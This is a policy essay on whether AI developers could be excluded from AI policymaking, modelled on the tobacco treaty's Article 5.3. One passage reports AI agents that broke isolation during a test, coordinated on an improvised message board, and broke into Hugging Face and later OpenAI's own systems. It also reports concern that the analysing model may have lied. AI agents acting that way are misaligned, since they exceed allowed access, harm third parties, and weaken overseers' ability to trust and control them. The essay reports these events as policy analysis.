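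Donors who have invested in AI companies raise a similar question. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. He is also a major donor to AI safety organisations. His investments do not determine what these organisations say. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a pause in training the most powerful models, which would have been bad for Anthropic's business. Still, officials who would want to know about an academic's grant from Google should also want to know when a safety organisation's donor has invested in AI companies.

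Applied strictly, the three premises might exclude an advocacy group that depends on a developer's money before they exclude the developer. Such a group has some interest in policies that keep the developer in business, and governments can make policy more easily without any particular advocacy group than without the companies that build the models. Few supporters of exclusion would want this result, which suggests that many of them object to what the companies want as well as to the companies' conflict of interest.

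Companies can also use the argument about funding against their critics. When the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog, attacked Google's funding of academics, Google dismissed the watchdog's work because Google's rival Oracle funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google was accepting the same view of industry money that they hold. Oracle's funding was worth knowing about, but it did not show that the watchdog had its facts wrong.

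Excluding developers also risks leaving policymaking to people who mostly agree with each other. The tobacco treaty's conferences ended up with a small group of NGOs, most of them from the health field. That did limited damage because the health groups had good evidence for the measures they wanted. Groups that campaign on AI disagree about much more basic questions, such as whether to prioritize discrimination and lost jobs or a possible catastrophe. If developers left, the best-funded of these groups would gain the most influence, and some of their money comes from AI.

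Advice was already concentrated in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of organisations' citations of their own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, and ten were businesses. Some of the 38 may cite themselves because they have done the best research on a subject, but an official who hears from only a few of them could mistake one organisation's view for a consensus.

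Governments could require everyone who advises on AI policy, including developers, professors and safety charities, to disclose their main funders and any financial stake in an AI company, with penalties for omissions. They could also pay for unions, patients' groups and others without AI money to take part, since a small group with no technical staff cannot easily answer a long consultation. Funding these groups would widen the range of views more than excluding developers would.

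## Whether AI developers could be excluded from policymaking

Suppose a country sets up a national AI agency to write safety rules for general-purpose models and check that developers follow them. To protect the agency from lobbying, the government copies the Article 5.3 guidelines and replaces "the tobacco industry" with "AI developers". The table applies the eight groups of recommendations to this agency.

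| Group | What the agency would have to do | What transfers easily | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Teach officials and the public how developers lobby and whom they fund | A public list of funders and lobbying campaigns | No simple message about harm, like the one that cigarettes kill |
| Contact | Meet developers only when regulation strictly requires it, in public if possible | Public hearings and published records | Models change so fast that contact is nearly always necessary; some security matters must stay secret |
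| Partnerships | Refuse joint projects, voluntary codes and help with drafting | Refusing company-drafted rules | Testing of unreleased models often depends on voluntary agreements |
| Conflicts of interest | Make officials declare and sell their shares, refuse gifts, and keep developers' staff off advisory bodies | Almost everything | Many experts have worked for developers or taken their money |
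| Information | Make developers report on training, tests, accidents, lobbying and donations, with penalties for false reports | Almost everything | The agency can't check a report on a model it can't examine |
| "Socially responsible" activities | Refuse donations and stop developers from publicising good works | Refusing gifts to the agency itself | The ban would cover useful safety research and free services for schools |
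| Preferential treatment | Give developers no subsidies, tax breaks or investment | Refusing special deals for one company | Many governments are trying to build up an AI industry |
| State-owned companies | Treat state-backed laboratories like private ones | Separating the regulator from the officials who manage the state's stake | Military laboratories work in secret |

The recommendations on conflicts of interest and on information apply best to AI, and together they make up 16 of the 34. An official who owns shares in a company should not regulate it, whether it sells cigarettes or software. The recommendations on charity and preferential treatment depend much more on the idea that tobacco is lethal and governments should not promote it. An agency could leave out those recommendations and still keep developers from writing its rules.

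The recommendation to meet companies only when "strictly necessary" needs rewriting for AI developers. A health ministry can avoid cigarette companies for months because cigarettes hardly change, but an agency following the same rule might meet AI developers every week. It would do better to limit the topics of the meetings. Like Dutch officials dealing with tobacco companies, it could restrict discussions to the technical details of carrying out an adopted policy, and hold separate meetings just to collect facts.

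### Who counts as an AI developer

The tobacco treaty defines the industry by what each company does. A similar definition is hard to write for AI because the same companies do several jobs. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and trains models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and train their own models. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

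A rule for companies that train large models would cover all three, and also Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which trains its own models. But it would miss TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips. TSMC would lose sales if a government limited the training of large models, but it has much less at stake in a rule on labelling AI-generated pictures. The agency could therefore treat companies that only supply chips or computing power as part of the industry for policies that affect developers' demand for those products, but not for other policies.

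Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and change it. Some are large companies, while others are university groups with no product to sell. Excluding all of them from policymaking would remove many of the independent researchers who could check the large companies' claims. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold based on training computation to identify the most capable models. A threshold of this kind would separate most of the university groups from the large developers.

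State-backed laboratories should count as developers, whether their owners are domestic or foreign. A government that pays for a national laboratory wants it to succeed, much as China's tobacco administration wants its company to sell cigarettes.

Academics and nonprofits with industry funding are the hardest case. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not take payment from developers for its independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that METR used about $400,000 worth of this access to investigate one incident at OpenAI. The tobacco guidelines tell governments not to let officials accept services in kind. If the agency applied the same standard to its advisers, it would have to turn METR away, as the tobacco treaty's Parties turned away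 Interpol because of its contract with Philip Morris.

That would be a mistake, because few outsiders know as much about how these models behave. The agency could instead ask how large and how recent the benefit is, and whether the company can withdraw it if it dislikes the results. The agency could also pay for the computing.

### Rights to petition and to be consulted

The United States has not ratified the tobacco treaty, and its constitution protects the right to petition the government. But in 1984, in a case about college teachers, the Supreme Court held that a state "must be free to consult or not to consult whomever it pleases", unless a statute limits it. An American AI agency could therefore refuse to meet OpenAI.

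The US government has limited freedom to penalise people for lobbying. In 2010 President Obama barred federally registered lobbyists from government advisory committees. Six lobbyists who wanted seats on trade advisory committees sued. Tatel (2014), in *Autor v. Pritzker*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that they had a viable claim, because the government was offering a valuable position on condition that they limit their use of a constitutional right. The court left the ban in place and told the lower court to weigh the government's reasons for it. Before the lower court ruled, the White House narrowed the ban to lobbyists who serve in an individual capacity, according to Justia's *Autor v. Pritzker* (2016).

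Congress had created those trade committees to hear from industry, and their members included representatives of Boeing and Chevron. The ban excluded a company's lobbyists but not its other staff. A rule that excluded anyone who works for an AI developer or owns shares in one would probably be easier to defend, because it would not depend on whether the person had lobbied. The rule would be harder to defend if Congress had created the committee to represent AI companies.

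Written comments are harder to exclude. As Tran and colleagues explain, American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. An agency that discarded developers' comments unread would risk a lawsuit, so complete exclusion would need a new statute. But agencies don't have to make the changes commenters request. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

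The guidelines' advice on political donations would also achieve little in the United States. Federal law already bars companies from donating directly to candidates for Congress, but since 2010 the Supreme Court has protected their independent spending. The guidelines let a government require disclosure of donations instead of banning them, which is probably as far as an American law could go against the AI super PACs.

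British American Tobacco went to court in Kenya to challenge an exclusion rule, a set of regulations that limited contact between officials and the tobacco industry. The company argued that no other industry faced such limits, including those that sold other harmful products (Kenya Law, 2019). It said that openness about lobbying and sensible rules on conflicts of interest would be enough. The argument was weak coming from a company that had once drafted Kenya's rules on tobacco growing, but an AI developer without such a record could make it more convincingly.

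The company lost in the Court of Appeal in 2017. Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Ltd. v. Ministry of Health* (2017) quotes the judges' view that the tobacco industry "cannot be compared to manufactures of other products" because of the harm tobacco does. The Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in November 2019, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Kenya, PLC v. Ministry of Health* (2019).

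This precedent would be of only limited help to an AI agency. The judges accepted unequal treatment because nobody in the case denied that tobacco is harmful, and a developer would certainly contest a similar claim about AI. The judges also found that the health ministry had properly consulted the tobacco companies before issuing the regulations. If it had refused to hear them, the government might have lost the case.

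The EU's founding treaty similarly requires the Commission to consult the "parties concerned" by its proposals. An open online consultation that gives everyone the same draft and deadline should satisfy that duty. None of these laws entitles a company to a private meeting or an early look at the text.

### What regulators can learn without the companies

*Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, a legal study, argues that industries are more likely to dominate their regulators when technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. But businesses cited published research much less than universities did in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, so the companies' advantage does not lie in published research. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the citations were to papers that had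 not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

Regulators lack information that AI developers have not published, such as test results, training records and the behaviour of models that only the developer can use. Two events in 2026 show how much regulators depend on companies for this information.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

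Outside testers did not have the models, so they could not have repeated this work. They still can't check most of it, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Just over four months earlier, Anthropic had described two other attacks openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them was much safer. The secrecy in December was reasonable, but it leaves everyone outside a small group relying on the word of the companies and the governments they told.

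Rules copied literally from the tobacco guidelines would have left it unclear whether an AI developer could warn officials about internet encryption. The guidelines allow only the contact that officials need to regulate the industry, and such a warning is not about regulating AI developers. Any rule for AI would need an exception for security warnings, preferably with a legal duty on developers to give them.

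In the second event, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days in total. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning.

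OpenAI decided most of the terms of the investigation. It chose the period the investigators could examine, which excluded a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

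At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. METR praised this cooperation, which clearly improved the report. But a company that disliked the early findings could have ended the investigation after the first set of transcripts.

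METR depends on companies inviting it in. It acknowledges that concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again influenced some of its wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It had far too much material to read, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

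According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A law could require this, and could oblige developers to report serious accidents, preserve the records and admit government inspectors, with penalties for false information. These requirements would not give developers any part in making policy. They would make it easier to exclude developers, because officials would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to find out what had happened.

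Legal powers would solve only part of the problem. The METR team talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how they had put the data together. A company forced to cooperate can hand over large numbers of documents and explain very little. The agency would therefore need engineers who know what to ask for and enough computing power to examine what it receives without using the developer's own model.

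### Government as customer, investor and security partner

Governments increasingly need AI, and the cloud services it runs on, to do their work. They don't need tobacco for this, though a finance ministry may depend on the tax from it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) used a sample of news articles to identify 27 ways the industry gains influence over regulation. They describe governments as "deeply dependent on Big Tech infrastructure" and found cases of serving public officials who owned stakes in companies. They note that their method can't show whether any of this changed a regulation.

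A government that buys AI models has to discuss its needs with developers, and a large contract gives a company regular access to senior officials. The government can put different people in charge of buying and regulating. Being a customer also gives it some leverage, since it can refuse to buy a model unless the developer hands over its test results.

A government investment is harder to manage, because a strict rule may reduce the value of the government's shares or leave a subsidised data centre half empty. It helps to separate the officials who manage the investment from those who write the rules, as the tobacco guidelines recommend for state cigarette companies. But both groups answer to the same cabinet, a problem that Japan and China have not solved for tobacco.

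The cryptography case is an example of developers acting as security partners. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the Trump administration and the two companies coordinated their public statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets. Coordinating was sensible, since contradictory announcements could have done more harm. However, the companies also used their statement to make a point about policy, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

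Goldwasser may well be right, but the view also suits companies that want to continue the research. Officials who rely on a company for the next warning may hesitate to impose an expensive rule on it. A government can reduce the risk by sending security reports to a separate agency, keeping its discussions off AI regulation, and publishing a record of the meetings once it is safe. It can't eliminate the risk, because a president or prime minister will hear from both agencies. This is probably the most serious of the four obstacles, because the law could define who counts as a developer and what developers must report but could not end the government's need for them.

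### Attempts to copy Article 5.3 for other industries

Campaigners and researchers have proposed Article 5.3 as a model for several other industries. Ralston, Bialous and Collin mention proposals covering alcohol, fossil fuels, agribusiness and makers of other products that damage health. Such rules have been proposed much more widely than they have been adopted.

Alcohol has come closest to having a similar rule. WHO's action plan on alcohol, which governments endorsed in 2022, has a principle on protecting policy from "commercial and other vested interests" that closely follows the wording of the tobacco treaty. But the plan is not binding, and it invites drinks companies to take their own measures.

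In 2017, WHO drafted a procedure to help governments check for conflicts of interest before they work with companies on nutrition. It leaves each decision to the government. WHO's rules for its own partnerships, adopted in 2016, forbid any engagement with tobacco and arms companies but ask only for "particular caution" with other businesses that harm health.

For years, campaigners against fossil fuels have asked for an equivalent of Article 5.3 in the UN climate talks. Since 2023 the organisers have asked participants to disclose whom they represent. Oil companies can still attend, and the head of the United Arab Emirates' state oil company chaired the 2023 conference. The proposals on agribusiness seem to have made the least progress.

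Governments have gone no further than disclosure and caution with the alcohol and fossil fuel industries, even though the evidence of harm is strong. These industries are large, many people use their products without much harm or can't yet do without them, and some governments own the companies. AI has more in common with them than with tobacco in all three respects. Article 5.3 is also a doubtful model in practice, even for tobacco, since most countries have carried out few of its guidelines.

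### Options short of exclusion

A government that rejects full exclusion can still adopt parts of it. The table ranks six measures by how much private influence each would remove compared with how much expertise the agency would lose.

| Rank | Measure | Would prevent | Would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking developers' evidence without giving them a say in the decision | Developers negotiating or blocking a rule from inside the process | Slanted evidence; pressure on ministers and legislators |
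| 2 | A bar on company-drafted rules | Officials adopting a company's text with loopholes they have not noticed | Officials borrowing ideas from published comments |
| 3 | Conflict rules for advisers | People with a salary, shares or a large grant from a developer shaping its regulation | Sympathy for the industry that has nothing to do with money |
| 4 | Published meeting logs | Secret lobbying of the officials they cover | Open lobbying; private messages; meetings with legislators whom the rule leaves out |
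| 5 | Funding disclosure | Hidden sponsorship of academics and campaign groups | Companies steering research by choosing what to fund |
| 6 | Waiting periods between jobs | Officials moving straight to a company they regulated | Moves after the period ends; company staff joining the government |

The agency should adopt the first two measures together. It would lose almost nothing, because it could still ask developers anything it likes. American air accident investigators similarly let aircraft makers supply engineers and help establish the facts of a crash, but write the analysis themselves. In AI policy, a developer could explain why a proposed test would not work, and the agency would then decide what to change. Everyone should see each draft at the same time, which would have prevented the leading American companies from getting an early look at the EU's code of practice.

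Conflict-of-interest rules for advisers could do more than meeting logs to prevent industry influence, but they are easy to make too strict. If the agency barred everyone who had ever taken money from a developer, it would lose many of the people who understand the models. It could instead bar only developers' current employees, shareholders and recent recipients of large grants from sitting on its committees, and require everyone else to declare their ties. Barred experts could still give evidence at hearings.

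Meeting logs work only if they cover the whole government. New Zealand's two registers of tobacco meetings did not cover companies' approaches to hospitals and MPs. A useful log would include calls, messages and any documents the company provided. It would also make the first two measures easier to enforce, because journalists could compare a company's proposals with the final rule.

Disclosing funding takes little effort. Birhane and colleagues name their funders, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, in a few lines at the end of their paper. Disclosure ranks low because readers may not know what to do with the information and because most researchers with industry money do honest work.

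Waiting periods come last because they could make it harder for the agency to hire. The tobacco guidelines published by WHO recommend only that officials give notice of a planned job in the industry. Banning officials from such jobs for a year or two would be stronger, but AI developers pay far more than governments, and a young engineer might refuse a public job that ruled out joining a developer straight afterwards. The agency could limit the ban to senior officials and those who had made decisions about a particular company.

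All six measures do little to limit agenda-setting, an important kind of influence that consists of shaping which problems politicians pay attention to. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way the industry gets what it wants. Companies can do this through speeches and published research, which no government should try to stop. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding for work on AI. An agency with its own engineers would need fewer meetings with developers and would be better at noticing problems that developers prefer not to discuss.
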